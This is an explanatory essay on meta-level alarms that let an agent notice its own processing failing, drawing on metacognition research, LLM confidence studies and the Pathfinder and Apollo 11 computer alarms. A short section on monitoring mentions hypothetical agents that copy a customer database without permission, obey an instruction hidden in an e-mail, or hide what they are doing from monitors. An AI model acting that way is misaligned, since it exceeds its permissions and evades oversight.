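# Meta-Level Alarms: How an Agent Can Detect That Its Own Processing Is Failing

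## What a meta-level alarm is

A meta-level alarm is a process inside an agent that monitors the agent's own processing, detects when it is failing, and can interrupt it. An agent here is anything that acts, observes the effect and adapts: a person, a robot or a program. Psychologists study the human version as metacognition, the monitoring and control of one's own thinking, and AI researchers have tried to build something like it into machines since at least the 1980s. The subject has become more important in practice with agents built on large language models (LLMs), the kind of program behind chatbots. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, describes such an agent as a model plus a "harness", ordinary code that calls the model repeatedly, runs its tools and passes back the results, with no person steering each step. An error at step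 five of fifty will therefore continue to the end unless something in the agent catches it.

A support desk is a good example of the processing at issue. *TickIt* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a program of the same name that ByteDance runs for customers of its cloud platform, Volcano Engine. Thousands of support requests, called tickets, arrive each day. Human analysts can close most of them, but a few need an engineer or a customer manager immediately. TickIt follows every conversation to identify those few.

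It does so with three fast processes. The first is a priority process, which decides which task comes first. An LLM sorts each ticket into a category such as system failure, customer complaint or asset loss, and any ticket that fits no category goes under "Others" and waits for the customer's next message. The second is gating, which lets some items through and holds the rest back. One cloud fault can produce many tickets, so before TickIt escalates a ticket it checks whether a similar issue has already been escalated, which spares the engineers repeat calls. Because there may be a great many escalated tickets to compare, this check uses the third process, a heuristic, which is a quick rule that is usually good enough but sometimes wrong. The LLM summarises the issue, a second model turns the summary into a vector *v* (a list of numbers, arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar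 lists), and TickIt picks the escalated ticket whose vector *vᵢ* has the highest cosine similarity to *v*, *v·vᵢ* / (‖*v*‖‖*vᵢ*‖), which is largest when the two vectors point the same way.

Suppose two unrelated faults hit the same storage product in one afternoon, and customers describe both as files that will not load. The filter may hold back the second fault's ticket as a duplicate because its nearest match is the first fault's ticket. The classifier has worked as intended, the comparison has returned a valid number, and no error message appears. An alarm would have to monitor the filter itself to catch this.

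### Two levels

The standard vocabulary for this arrangement comes from the psychology of memory. In *Metamemory*, Nelson and Narens (1990) divided cognition into an object level and a meta level, terms they borrowed from the mathematician Hilbert and the philosopher Carnap. The object level does the task by perceiving, choosing goals, reasoning and acting. The meta level deals with the object level through two flows, monitoring and control. Monitoring carries information about the object level up to the meta level, and control carries commands down to start, continue or stop an action. Nelson and Narens compared the two flows to the listening and speaking ends of a telephone handset. Control by itself brings back no information, so a system needs both to correct itself.

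The meta level contains a model of the object level, something like a running simulation, but the object level has no model of the meta level. In Nelson and Narens's example, two department chairmen who discuss each other's departments do not form a meta level, because neither is above the other. In the support desk, the classifier, the filter and the vector comparison all belong to the object level. A meta-level process would store some expected behavior for them, such as the share of tickets the filter normally holds back, and could loosen the filter or switch it off.

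Nelson and Narens were writing about students, not software. A student preparing for an exam decides how well she needs to know each item, studies it, judges how well she knows it now, and moves on when the judgement reaches the standard. If she misjudges what she knows, she stops too early or too late. In an experiment that Nelson had run with Leonesio, college students could study each item for as long as they liked and were told to continue until they were sure of recalling it. They later recalled 49% of the items. Their control had followed their monitoring, but the monitoring was wrong, so they stopped too early. The students got only one study session per item, and Nelson and Narens left open whether repeated sessions would change the result. They concluded that one should treat a person's reports about her own mind as readings from an imperfect instrument, which can still be useful.

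Even accurate monitoring is useless if the mechanism that receives the information cannot act on it. Nelson and Narens called such a mechanism "spylike" and compared it to a time traveller who may not alter history. *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (2026), a set of tests for LLMs, adds the reverse case, control without monitoring, where a system applies the same policy to good and bad outputs.

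Both cases occur in current models. In *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It*, Cao, Qin and colleagues (2026) asked nine LLMs to rate, from 0 to 1, their chance of solving a problem before they tried it and their confidence after they had answered. Higher ratings went with more correct answers, so the models had a usable signal. But their reasoning did not consistently get longer or shorter when they reported lower confidence.

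Cao and colleagues then added the missing control from outside. They fitted a small classifier to the two confidence numbers on 100 practice problems, and used its output after each attempt to decide whether to accept the answer or try again. On 1,859 questions in science, programming and image reasoning, this raised the accuracy of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 48.3% to 56.9%, and the average cost per question from $0.29 to $0.78. "Budget forcing", which adds a cue such as "Wait" whenever the model finishes before a set amount of reasoning, however confident it is, reached 51.5% at $0.67 per question. Making four attempts at every question and combining them in a final step reached 53.7% at $1.42.

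The alarm-like part accounts for only some of the gain, because the system also told each new attempt what the model had doubted about the earlier ones, and a separate step chose among the finished answers. On the easiest programming problems, accuracy fell slightly, from 95.4% to 94.7%. Still, the extra effort helped more when a signal directed it than when every question got the same treatment, as one would expect if the models had been monitoring without control.

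Most deployed agents seem to lack even this much. Upreti, Sypherd and Belle (2026), in *Agentic Cognitive Depth*, describe the usual design as an LLM in a loop with planning, memory, tools and control flow, and find that it usually lacks a layer to monitor and regulate the whole run. They write that routines that have the model reflect and retry come closest, but these tend to revise a single answer without changing the rest of the run. Some research prototypes go further. The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) lists several, including AutoCrit, which puts separate agents for reasoning, critique and monitoring into one feedback loop to stop errors from spreading.

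### Cheap, always on and usually silent

Deliberate reasoning about one's own reasoning also happens at the meta level, but it is not an alarm. A programmer does it when she stops for an hour to consider whether her whole approach to a bug is mistaken, and an LLM agent does it when it writes a page of criticism of its own plan. This kind of reasoning is slow, so an agent can do it only occasionally, and something must first prompt the agent to begin.

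An alarm fills that gap. It runs all the time, uses little computation, and has no visible effect while the processing is sound. In *Varieties of Metacognition in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2008), the philosopher and AI researcher Aaron Sloman described an alarm module as "always on" and reliant on fast pattern recognition instead of reasoning. Sloman also argued on engineering grounds for keeping the monitor separate from the modules it watches. Otherwise, every module needs its own code to test whether it should continue and, if not, which module should take over, which is wasteful and error-prone.

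*Toward Artificial Metacognition* (Shakarian, 2026) draws much the same line between automatic and deliberate metacognition, following the psychologist John Flavell. Automatic metacognition includes cues that arrive without an explanation, such as a quick feeling that an answer is right. The paper's AI example is a program that solves Sudoku. One neural network fills in the grid, another marks the entries that look wrong, and a conventional solver then corrects those entries. Like a hunch, a mark comes with no explanation of what is wrong. It only has to direct the solver, which takes more computation, to the right entry.

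Because of this division of labour, an alarm's usefulness depends on how the system responds to warnings as well as on the alarm's accuracy. Shakarian cites a system for turning word problems into equations, whose error cues had a precision of 0.488, meaning that slightly more than half of the warnings fell on correct output. The system could still get 87.7% of its problems right because a warning only led to a second look by a stronger model, though measuring how much the warnings contributed would require a comparison with the same system without them. Shakarian also points to a mathematical result that, for a certain kind of classification task, even a very accurate error detector may fail to improve the final answers if the system can respond to a warning only by reclassifying.

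Some recent designs combine fast and slow monitoring. *Deep Search with Hierarchical Meta-Cognitive Monitoring Inspired by Cognitive Neuroscience* (2026) concerns agents that answer hard questions through many rounds of searching and reasoning, where an early mistake can affect every later step. It gives such an agent a fast monitor, which checks consistency with the evidence, and a slow one, which draws on past experience to reflect and change course. The fast monitor is the alarm. The distinction is not always so clear. The confidence score that Cao and colleagues used is available after every attempt, as an alarm signal should be, but the model has to generate more text each time to assess itself.

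### Alarms about the world and alarms about processing

An ordinary alarm warns of something in the world, such as a fire or an approaching car. A meta-level alarm warns of a problem in the agent itself, for example that its filter has been discarding what mattered or that its reasoning has been going in circles. A similar distinction in fire alarm systems determines whether to call the fire brigade or a technician. The National Fire Protection Association's *Fire Alarm Basics* lists separate conditions that a fire alarm panel can show. An "alarm" condition means an immediate threat to life, property or mission, as when a smoke detector sends its signal. A "trouble" condition, as Consulting-Specifying Engineer's *Which fire alarm signal should be used?* explains, is an abnormal condition within the fire alarm system itself, such as an electrical ground fault.

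The comparison is imperfect because this kind of trouble signal covers equipment faults, and the support desk's filter had none. The filter ran exactly as written but gave a bad result. It was more like a working smoke detector installed in the wrong corner of the room. A check for ground faults would not reveal the bad placement.

Alarms about processing can be hard to tell from alarms about the world, because evidence about processing often comes from the world. A driver who brakes for a car she had not seen is responding to the car. If she then realises that she has been staring at the navigation screen for several seconds, she has learned something about her attention, and the remedy is to look up more, which would be a good idea even if that car had never come. At the support desk, a message that a database is down is news about the world, and the right response is to call an engineer.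 A customer's third message about a ticket that the filter has held back is also an event in the world, but it is evidence that the filter is making a mistake. As a practical test, an alarm is about processing if the right response changes how the agent selects or reasons, and about the world if it changes only what the agent does next.

Many older designs did not separate alarms about the outside world from alarms about the agent's own processing. Sloman's *Damasio, Descartes, Alarms and Meta-management* (1998) describes an architecture with one or more global alarm systems alongside "meta-management", his term for monitoring, evaluating and redirecting one's own internal processes. In 2008, Sloman still described an alarm that monitored processes "possibly both external and internal", and its responses included freezing and fleeing. This makes sense for an animal, since a predator and a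 badly chosen goal may both require it to drop what it is doing at once. But it makes the older literature hard to use as evidence about meta-level alarms, because a system that reacts well to sudden danger may still be bad at noticing its own errors.

Hudlicka and Lesser (1984) described a purer case, and one of the earliest, in *Meta-Level Control Through Fault Detection and Diagnosis*. They observed that complex problem-solving programs used a fixed control strategy for determining what to work on next, which could lead to incorrect or inefficient processing when a task had unusual features. Their remedy was a meta-level component that detected and diagnosed faults in the program's own strategy.

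### Competence and misconduct

A meta-level alarm tests whether an agent is still doing its task competently. Developers also monitor agents for forbidden actions, such as leaking private data or deceiving a user, but a separate monitor should check for those, using a record of what the agent is permitted to do. A meta-level alarm should fire when an agent sends the same reply to the same ticket eleven times, even though this probably breaks no rule. If an agent copies a customer database without permission because this is the quickest way to finish, the permission monitor should catch it, since the agent may be reasoning very well.

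Upreti and colleagues propose measures of metacognitive monitoring that illustrate how to test an agent's competence. The measures include whether the agent's confidence matches its success as tasks get harder, whether it can predict its own performance, whether it spends more computation on difficult problems, and whether it detects a failure without a prompt. In one procedure, an evaluator gives the agent a task with no solution and observes what it does. None of the listed measures concerns permission or harm. Upreti and colleagues leave the benchmark itself to later work, so they don't show how well any agent performs on these measures.

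The two kinds of failure can coincide. An agent that obeys an instruction hidden in a customer's e-mail has both drifted off its task and become dangerous, so both monitors should react. But success at one job is weak evidence of success at the other. An alarm with a good record on unconcealed mistakes, such as those of a faulty duplicate filter, has not been tested against an agent that hides what it is doing.

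### The working parts

Every meta-level alarm has five parts. In an alarm on the duplicate filter, for example, the process watched is the filter. The warning signal is a number that tends to rise when the filter fails, such as the share of held-back tickets whose customers write again within the hour. The decision rule determines whether the alarm fires, most simply by comparing that number with a threshold. The interrupt suspends the filter, so that tickets go straight to the engineers. The response is whatever the agent does next to find the cause and repair it. In some designs, such as the metacognitive loop (note an anomaly, assess it, guide a response into place), most of the machinery is for the response.

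## How priority, gating and heuristics fail without noticing

The support desk's duplicate filter can hold back the wrong ticket even when its code runs as written. The rules that decide which task runs first and which goals the agent considers can fail in the same way. Priority failures are the easiest to study because they occurred on two spacecraft computers during missions, and the engineers later described step by step what had happened.

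### Mars Pathfinder: the urgent task that had to wait

NASA's Mars Pathfinder landed on 4 July 1997. A few days later, soon after it began collecting weather data, its computer started resetting itself. Reeves, who led the flight software team, explained why in an e-mail, *What really happened on Mars?* (1997). He wrote it because a second-hand summary by Jones (1997) was circulating under the same title.

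One processor ran all of the spacecraft's tasks. It always ran the highest-priority task that was ready, interrupting a lower-priority one if necessary. Many of the instruments shared a data bus, which ran on a fixed cycle of 0.125 seconds. A scheduler task set up the bus traffic for the next cycle, and a distributor task passed on the data from the last one. The scheduler had the highest priority of any mission task and the distributor the third highest. The weather task was near the bottom, with many medium-priority tasks in between.

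Most tasks read their bus data from shared memory, but the weather task received its data as messages through a pipe. The pipe relied on a list inside the operating system, and a lock let only one task use the list at a time.

1. The weather task took the lock. Before it had finished releasing it, medium-priority tasks woke up and took the processor.
2. The distributor woke up and took the processor from them. It tried to send new data to the weather task, found the lock taken, and had to wait.
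3. The processor went back to the medium-priority tasks, since they outranked the weather task. The weather task could not run, so it could not release the lock.
4. The scheduler woke up to prepare the next cycle, checked whether the distributor had finished, and found that it had not. It declared an error, and the computer reset.

Each choice of what to run next followed the priority rule, but together the choices produced priority inversion, in which a high-priority task waits for a low-priority one while unrelated medium-priority tasks keep both from running. Tindell, who commented on the case in the RISKS Forum, an online digest about computer failures, wrote that this had happened many times in many projects.

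The scheduler's check was a small meta-level alarm. It ran in every cycle, took almost no processor time and could stop everything else. The inversion would have delayed a check in a lower-priority task, but it could not delay this one because it ran in the task with the highest priority. However, the check only tested whether the distributor had finished by its deadline. It had no information about locks, so a distributor that was merely slow or had crashed would have set off the same error.

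The reset cleared the blockage by restarting all the hardware and software. According to Reeves, the spacecraft kept all the data it had already collected, and the reset only delayed the rest of that day's planned activities until the next day, although Jones wrote in his summary that each reset lost data. The reset didn't fix the cause, so the fault could recur whenever the weather task and the medium-priority tasks were busy at the same time.

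The team needed a second computer and a detailed log to find the cause. The flight software included a tool that recorded events inside the operating system, but it produced more data than the spacecraft could send to Earth, so the team repeatedly ran the same activities in the laboratory. Reeves recounts in a later article, *Priority Inversion*, that they reproduced the fault, traced it to the lock and identified a likely repair in less than 18 hours. He agreed with Jones that they could never have found the fault without such tools.

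The team fixed the problem with priority inheritance, which Schneider (1998), also in the RISKS Forum, credits to a paper by Sha, Rajkumar and Lehoczky. Under priority inheritance, a low-priority task that holds a lock needed by a higher-priority task temporarily runs at the higher priority. At step 3, the weather task would have run ahead of the medium-priority tasks, released the lock and returned to its usual priority. The operating system already offered this option, but its supplier had left it off by default to save time. Turning it on affected every lock of the same kind, so the team asked the supplier to analyse the side effects and tested the change extensively before sending it to Mars. Tindell describes a cruder remedy in Windows NT, which changed the priorities of randomly selected tasks so that any inversion might eventually go away. This method requires no diagnosis but does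 not guarantee that a task will meet its deadline.

The team had seen the fault before landing but could not reproduce it. They gave it a low priority, partly because they knew the spacecraft would recover by resetting. Their tests had also used lower data rates than the mission achieved. Reeves defends the decision, and it did the mission no lasting harm. Still, the case shows how reliable recovery can remove the pressure to find out why an alarm fired.

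### Apollo 11: too much work for the time

Twenty-eight years earlier, the guidance computer of the Apollo 11 lunar module had raised five alarms in under five minutes during its descent to the Moon. The computer had more work than it could do, and no lock was involved.

Its scheduling program, the Executive, also ran the highest-priority job first. Every job held a small block of memory, called a core set, until it finished, even while suspended. Jobs with a lot of vector arithmetic needed a second block, called a VAC area. There were eight core sets and five VAC areas. The most important job, SERVICER, calculated the craft's position and issued commands for thrust and attitude. A clock started a new copy of it every two seconds. Eyles (2004), who helped program the landing software, writes in *Tales from the Lunar Module Guidance Computer* that SERVICER had the lowest priority of the jobs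 active during the landing because it was by far the longest.

The extra load came from a radar that the crew would need only later, to find the command module in orbit. Two electrical signals in its interface were out of step, so the interface sent the computer a stream of meaningless counter updates. MIT Instrumentation Laboratory's *Exegesis of the 1201 and 1202 Alarms* (1969), a memo from the organisation that wrote the software, puts the maximum at 12,800 updates per second. Each took 11.72 microseconds, so together they could take up 15% of the computer's time. Eyles writes that the engineers' working estimate of the actual loss was about 13%.

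The programmers had planned for losses from unknown sources, but only up to about 10%. On these figures the jobs needed 1.80 seconds of each two-second cycle and had only 1.74, so 0.06 seconds of work was left undone each cycle. All of it was SERVICER's, because SERVICER ran last. The clock started new copies of SERVICER whether or not the old ones had finished, and the unfinished copies kept their memory. The Executive raised alarm 1202 when a job needed a core set and none was free, and alarm 1201 when a job needed a VAC area and none was free.

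The alarm triggered a restart, which cleared all the jobs and resumed only those that the programmers had marked in advance as essential. Each resumed from a recently saved point, and only the newest copy of SERVICER came back. The MIT memo rejects the alternative of having the Executive drop the lowest-priority waiting job, because a low-priority job may be crucial, as SERVICER was.

During the braking phase this worked very well. The restart cleared the backlog and removed a display of radar data that Buzz Aldrin had requested, which had used up the last of the computer's spare time. When he requested it again, the alarm came back, and he noticed the connection. But in the next phase the computer also had to let the crew change the landing site, and the essential jobs alone needed more time than was available. Three alarms came within about 40 seconds. Each restart cleared the queue without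 reducing the load. The alarms stopped only when Neil Armstrong took over part of the steering by hand, which left the computer with less to calculate.

Alarm 1202 showed that the core sets had run out, but not which jobs held them or what had slowed those jobs down. Mission Control allowed the landing to continue because a recent review had classed the alarm as tolerable unless it came too often or the craft left its path. Applying that rule did not require knowing the cause. George Silver, an engineer watching on television at home, remembered that the radar interface had caused wild counter activity in a test of an earlier lunar module. His explanation reached MIT's representatives in Houston the next morning, less than an hour before the lunar module was due to leave the Moon.

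The memo shows how much the alarm codes left to be worked out. Only three of the jobs that could run during the landing needed a VAC area, and there were five areas, so alarm 1201 could occur only if the Executive had scheduled some job more than once. Decades later, people close to the software still disagreed about the cause. Adler, another of the programmers, recalled in *Apollo 11 Program Alarms* (1998) that jobs to process the useless radar data had filled the core sets, whereas Eyles and the memo attribute the alarms to the counter updates and the unfinished copies of SERVICER. The memo is probably more reliable, since it was written two weeks after the landing with the program's job table at hand.

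Pathfinder's alarm compared one task with its deadline, so it could fire in the first bad cycle, but it covered only that task. Apollo's alarm fired later, after enough unfinished work had piled up, but it could catch a backlog in any job and from any cause, including an unforeseen one. Apollo's response was also more selective. It kept the landing going, whereas a Pathfinder reset ended the day's work, but this depended on the programmers having remembered every essential job.

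Both differ from the standard safety device for computers of this kind, the watchdog timer, which is a counter, usually in separate hardware, that restarts the computer when it runs out. Healthy software resets the counter regularly, so it runs out only if the software is stuck. Apollo's hardware had this type of protection, which forced a restart if the program appeared to be in an endless loop. But a watchdog can detect only that the code responsible for resetting it has stopped. On Pathfinder the medium-priority tasks ran normally throughout, and if one of them had been resetting a watchdog, the timer would never have run out. The Apollo computer was also busy with real work. Detecting these failures required checking whether particular work was getting done.

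### Gating: the goal that never comes up

A priority rule orders tasks that are already under way. Gating comes earlier and determines which goals the agent considers at all. *Alarms*, a 1995 conference paper by Norman and Long, describes such a gate for a program that runs a simulated warehouse. The program creates its own goals, such as preparing a customer's order, restocking or tidying a room. It may have many goals at once, and even deciding which deserve attention takes computation, so it needs a way to choose that uses little computation.

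Norman and Long's alarm is part of the object level, because it signals that a goal is due and does not test whether the agent's processing is sound. "Goal alarm" is a clearer name for it here. The idea that an urgent goal should be able to interrupt other work goes back at least to Herbert Simon in the 1960s.

Each goal alarm has an intensity that changes with time. The agent estimates the goal's deadline and how long the work will take, and subtracts one from the other to get the last sensible moment to start, *t*_max. It also sets an earliest sensible moment, *t*₀, since there is no point in taking frozen food out of storage hours before the customer comes. Between the two, the intensity rises in a straight line from a starting value *i*₀ to a maximum *i*_max, which reflects the goal's importance:

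*i*(*t*) = *i*₀ + (*i*_max − *i*₀) × (*t* − *t*₀) / (*t*_max − *t*₀)

The agent considers the goal only when this intensity reaches a threshold. All goals share the same threshold, and it rises as the agent gets busier.

Suppose a customer will collect an order at minute 55 and packing takes 15 minutes, so the agent should start by minute 40. The goal's intensity rises steadily from 0.2 at minute 10 to 0.6 at minute 40. With a threshold of 0.4, the agent considers the goal at minute 25, 15 minutes before it needs to start. If the agent is busy and the threshold is 0.7, the intensity stops at 0.6, the agent never considers the goal, and the order isn't ready when the customer arrives. The intensity and the comparison were both correct, and the mechanism does not record what it left out.

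Norman and Long also allow for surprises. If the customer arrives early, the program treats this as a danger to the goal and temporarily raises the intensity, which may push it over the threshold. But this works only for dangers the program has been set up to detect. The time estimate can also be wrong. If the packing takes 25 minutes, it should start by minute 30, but the intensity keeps rising until minute 40 as if there were still time.

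In his doctoral thesis, *Motivation-based direction of planning attention in agents with goal autonomy*, Norman (1997) worked out how to set the threshold. The agent calculates from its planned work how often it has time to consider a new goal. If goal alarms fire more often than that, the threshold rises by a small step, and if they fire less often, it falls. The threshold cannot rise above the average importance of the actions in the agent's current plan, weighted towards those it will carry out soon. A goal whose intensity exceeds this limit will therefore always get through, however busy the agent is.

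The ceiling helps a busy agent notice vital goals, but only if the agent has judged their importance correctly. An agent should still notice an important order while it is tidying up, and it can safely forget the tidying while it handles the order. If the agent gave the order a maximum of 0.6 when it deserved 0.9, the gate will shut the order out for as long as the threshold stays above 0.6, and comparing the maximum with the threshold won't reveal the mistake.

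Norman acknowledges that a deadline can pass without the agent considering the goal. In his simulation, the goal of tidying one room reached its maximum intensity at 2 p.m., but the threshold was too high for the goal alarm to fire until 8 p.m. The delay was harmless, even desirable, because the agent had been preparing customers' orders. The same delay would have been a serious failure if the goal had been to prepare an order for 3 p.m. The agent may be unable to tell a working gate from a failed one, because both hold back goals whose intensity is below the threshold.

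A monitor does have some evidence to use, however. In Norman's design, the agent deletes a goal alarm only after it has fired, so a goal that never got through the gate stays on the list after its last sensible moment has passed. A meta-level alarm could periodically count such goals, perhaps giving more weight to those with firm deadlines. It would only have to compare each goal's last sensible moment with the current time, without planning for any of the goals.

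### Heuristics: what a relevance rule leaves out

A gate has a list of the goals it is holding back, but a relevance heuristic may leave no list of what it skipped, because its purpose is to avoid examining most of the available information. Finding what matters without examining everything is one version of the frame problem, which began in the late 1960s as a technical problem in the logic of AI and later became a topic in philosophy. *The frame problem in cognition, emotions, and decision-making* (Silenzi, 2026) divides the problem into two requirements: the agent must select relevant information quickly enough to act, and the selection must be adequate for the task.

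The philosopher Daniel Dennett illustrated the problem in 1984 with three imaginary robots. Each has to fetch its spare battery from a room that contains a time bomb. The first pulls out the vehicle holding the battery without considering that the bomb, which is on the same vehicle, will come along. Its designers build a second robot that works out the side effects of its actions. The bomb explodes just after this robot has proved that moving the vehicle will not change the color of the walls. The third robot can tell relevant effects from irrelevant ones, but the bomb goes off while it is still outside the room, listing thousands of irrelevant effects to ignore.

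A practical agent has to use a rule that skips most possibilities without examining them. Something is relevant if it would improve the agent's chance of success, but the agent often cannot know whether it would without examining it. To check everything the rule skipped, the agent would have to do the search that the rule was meant to avoid. The first robot's rule, whatever it was, left out the bomb's position, and checking the facts that the rule did select would have found no errors.

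Adding a second rule to check the first does not solve this, because the second rule also has to leave things out. Silenzi traces this regress to the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who argued that a system of rules always needs a further rule to determine which ones apply. Lowe, another philosopher, gives the example of a diner who is reading a menu when an alarm sounds and smoke appears outside the window. A program for reading menus and a program for dealing with fires might each work well, but neither can determine which one the situation calls for.

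Some philosophers think that emotions solve the problem for people. Ronald de Sousa argues that emotions make a few features of a situation stand out, which saves the person from weighing every option. In the neurologist Antonio Damasio's version, an unpleasant bodily feeling marks an option as bad before deliberate reasoning begins. Silenzi concludes that emotions speed up the choice but do not guarantee that it is adequate. Wild, one of the critics she discusses, points out that tossing a coin also narrows the options quickly. Speed is therefore no evidence that a rule has kept the right things, and human intuitions are sometimes wrong too.

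A monitor can check a relevance rule by its consequences, without having to judge relevance itself and so face the same problem as the process it monitors. Pathfinder's check and the Apollo alarm each tested for a result that sound processing should not produce, without searching for the lock or the faulty radar interface. For a relevance rule, a monitor can count missed deadlines, repeated failures or actions that change nothing. This takes a small, fixed amount of processing, however many possibilities the rule has skipped.

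Dreyfus could reply that choosing which consequences to watch is also a judgement about relevance. It is, so the regress remains, but the agent does not have to face it at every step because people can make that judgement once, when they design the agent. The list of consequences can be short because very different faults have the same few effects. For example, Apollo's designers wanted its restart mainly to protect against power interruptions and other hardware faults, but it also handled an overload whose cause they had not expected.

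Watching consequences works better for Silenzi's requirement of speed than for the requirement of selecting the right things. The second and third robots failed because they were too slow. A monitor with a clock and an estimate of the time left could have interrupted them before the explosion without considering any side effects. The first robot was fast and, by its own standards, successful until the bomb went off. When a rule quickly selects the wrong things, the first sign may be the harm itself. A monitor is then useful only if the early harms are small enough to survive and similar enough for the agent to learn from, which is often true at a support desk but rarely true with bombs.

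The monitor can also be built on wrong assumptions. In January 1968, during an unmanned test of the first lunar module, software that checked the descent engine's thrust found it too low and shut the engine down. The engine was working, but shortly before the flight engineers had decided to open a fuel valve later than usual, so the fuel had further to travel at ignition. Eyles explains that the programmers could easily have made the monitor wait longer, but nobody had told them about the change. A monitor that checks an agent's own processing also depends on up-to-date information about what results are normal.

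### The traces each failure leaves

A monitor can look for traces of each kind of failure without repeating the work. Most of these traces also have harmless explanations, so they justify suspicion but don't prove a failure.

| Failure | Observable trace | Harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A low-priority task blocks an urgent one | The urgent task misses its deadline while less urgent tasks make progress | The urgent task had an unusually large amount to do |
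| Too much work for the time available | Unfinished copies of a job pile up, and the backlog returns after each restart | A short peak in demand, which one restart clears |
| A gate shuts out a goal that matters | The goal's last sensible starting time passes and the agent has never considered it | The goal was less important than the work that displaced it |
| A heuristic leaves out something relevant | The same kind of attempt fails repeatedly, or problems recur among the items that the rule set aside | The task is hard, or the agent has been unlucky |

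The last row is the least reliable because the agent may never see the consequences of an omission. If the duplicate filter wrongly holds back a customer's ticket, the customer may move to another company without writing again, and the desk's records will look as though the filter had worked correctly.

The desk could look for such cases by having someone read a random sample of the held-back tickets. This takes much less work than reading all of them, but it finds rare errors slowly. If the filter is wrong about 1% of the tickets it holds back, a sample of 50 has only about a 40% chance of including a mistake (1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.39), while a sample of 300 has about a 95% chance.

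## How an alarm interrupts ongoing processing

When the alarms on Pathfinder and Apollo fired, they restarted the computer. A restart requires no understanding of the fault, but it discards work in progress. An agent in the middle of a long task usually needs an interrupt that lets it set its work aside, deal with the problem, and then resume. In *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition*, Simon (1967) worked out what such an interrupt requires. His subject was human behavior, but he treated the mind as an information processor, so the same requirements apply to machines.

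### Rules for stopping

Simon assumed that human thinking is basically serial, able to work on only a few items at a time. A serial processor can still do complicated things if its programs call one another. In Simon's example, a program for walking to the 1400 block calls a program for walking one block, then a program for crossing an intersection, and repeats both until it gets there. Each program has to end before control can return to the one that called it, so the processor needs rules for when to end each program.

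Simon listed four conditions that end a program. In *achievement*, the program has reached its goal, such as a proof of a theorem. In *satisficing*, it has found a result that is good enough, such as a chess move that wins at least a pawn. In *impatience*, a set amount of time has run out, and the program may use the best option found so far. In *discouragement*, the program has tried a certain set of methods and all of them have failed.

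Impatience and discouragement are already crude checks on the agent's own processing. They depend only on how the search has gone, whereas achievement and satisficing compare a result with the goal. A student who gives up on a proof after an hour has learned that her approach isn't working, even if she has learned nothing about whether the theorem is true.

The checks are crude because they ignore the reason for the lack of progress. A one-hour limit stops a student who is one line from the end as readily as one who keeps repeating the same steps. The checks also have limited effect, because ending a program only returns control to the program that called it, which may call it again. A check that is a step inside the program won't run if the program gets stuck before reaching it.

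### What an interrupt requires

Rules for stopping allow other goals to wait in a queue. Simon pointed out that a queue works only if the goals take up a small fraction of the available time and each one arises early enough. Hunger, for example, has to begin long enough before starvation to leave time to find food. Some needs cannot wait for the current program to end, so he added an interrupt system with two requirements:

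1. Some processing must go on almost continuously to notice conditions that call for an interruption. It can run alongside the main work, or a single processor can switch rapidly between the two.
2. The noticing program must be able to set the current programs aside. The agent may then abandon them or resume them later.

Resuming an interrupted task takes more machinery than abandoning it, because the processor has to keep its place at every level of the task. A walker who stops to help someone must remember both where she was going and which street she was about to cross. Apollo's guidance computer kept its place in essential jobs by saving restart points.

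Simon named three kinds of events that interrupt people: sudden, intense stimuli; bodily needs; and associations in memory that arouse anxiety. A bodily need grows the longer it goes unmet and interrupts when it crosses a threshold, much as a goal alarm does in Norman and Long's warehouse. None of these events specifically indicates that the person's thinking has gone wrong.

Simon's theory contains checks on processing that can end only one program, and an interrupt that can set any program aside but mostly responds to things other than how processing is going. A meta-level alarm combines the two: it applies tests like impatience and discouragement from outside a program, and can set aside a program that fails one.

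### Three layers and a global alarm

In *Beyond Shallow Models of Emotion*, Sloman (2001) describes H-CogAff, a design for a whole mind that builds on Simon's ideas. The design came out of the Cognition and Affect project at the University of Birmingham, and the H stands for "human". H-CogAff has three layers, all running at the same time.

The *reactive* layer responds immediately to whatever it detects. Sloman suggests that a fairly sophisticated insect might need only this layer and an alarm. The *deliberative* layer does "what if" reasoning: it constructs possible actions, compares them and chooses one. It is slower and can handle only a little at once. The *meta-management* layer oversees the agent's internal processes and can, for instance, replace a way of deliberating that isn't working. Sloman credits Luc Beaudoin with pointing out the need for this layer and naming it. Beaudoin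 analysed some of its requirements in his 1994 doctoral thesis.

Deliberation is slow, but it saves an agent from having to store a reaction for every situation. Sloman accepts that reactions alone could in principle produce the same behavior, but he thinks a brain large enough to store them all would probably not fit in the physical universe. An agent that relies on deliberation, however, needs protection from events that happen faster than it can think.

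The global alarm takes input from all three layers, and from perception and action, and can send control signals back to all of them. No part of the architecture has total control, so the alarm can also interrupt meta-management, which is useful if an agent is stuck in reflection.

The alarm is hard to classify as either object level or meta level. Sloman says that one could count it as part of the reactive layer, but that it acts as a meta-level alarm whenever its input comes from deliberation instead of the outside world. Beaudoin, Pudło and Hyniewska (2020), in *Mental Perturbance*, distinguish the two cases by their triggers. An angry glare sets off an alarm through perception, whereas suddenly realising that a plan may have a disastrous side effect sets one off through the contents of deliberation.

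### Fast, crude and trainable

An alarm has to act before the process it interrupts does damage. Sloman gives the example of a person who steps on an unstable rock and would fall before she could reason about her balance. Sloman's alarm therefore relies on pattern recognition. An alarm that reasoned would also compete with deliberation for the same limited capacity, so running it constantly would slow the work it was supposed to protect.

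Sloman calls such alarms "stupid" and notes in his 2008 paper that they can produce both false positives and false negatives. These errors occur because a pattern simple enough to check quickly will match some sound processing and miss some unsound processing. For example, an alarm that fires when a software agent issues the same command four times will catch an agent that is stuck, but it will also interrupt one that is sensibly checking whether a server has restarted. Requiring ten repetitions would avoid interrupting the agent that is checking the server, but it would let the stuck one run longer. Neither version would catch an agent that keeps repeating the same action but words each command differently.

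Training can reduce both kinds of error, and Sloman thinks it necessary because neither evolution nor a designer can foresee every change in the environment. Simon had already described how learning can change which stimuli interrupt an agent and improve its response to them. The ongoing program can also come to handle some of what the alarm used to handle. A novice cyclist who tries to hold a conversation keeps breaking off to attend to the road. With practice, balancing becomes part of the program she is running while she talks, and the interruptions become rare.

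Learning can also make things worse. Simon warned that when the response to an interruption fails, the painful consequences may make the next response hastier and less suitable. Learning from alarms about processing is further complicated because an agent that abandons a plan after a warning never finds out whether the plan would have worked, so it may be unable to tell a correct alarm from a false one. Sometimes resuming the interrupted plan gives the agent better training data but lets some bad plans continue.

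### The attention filter

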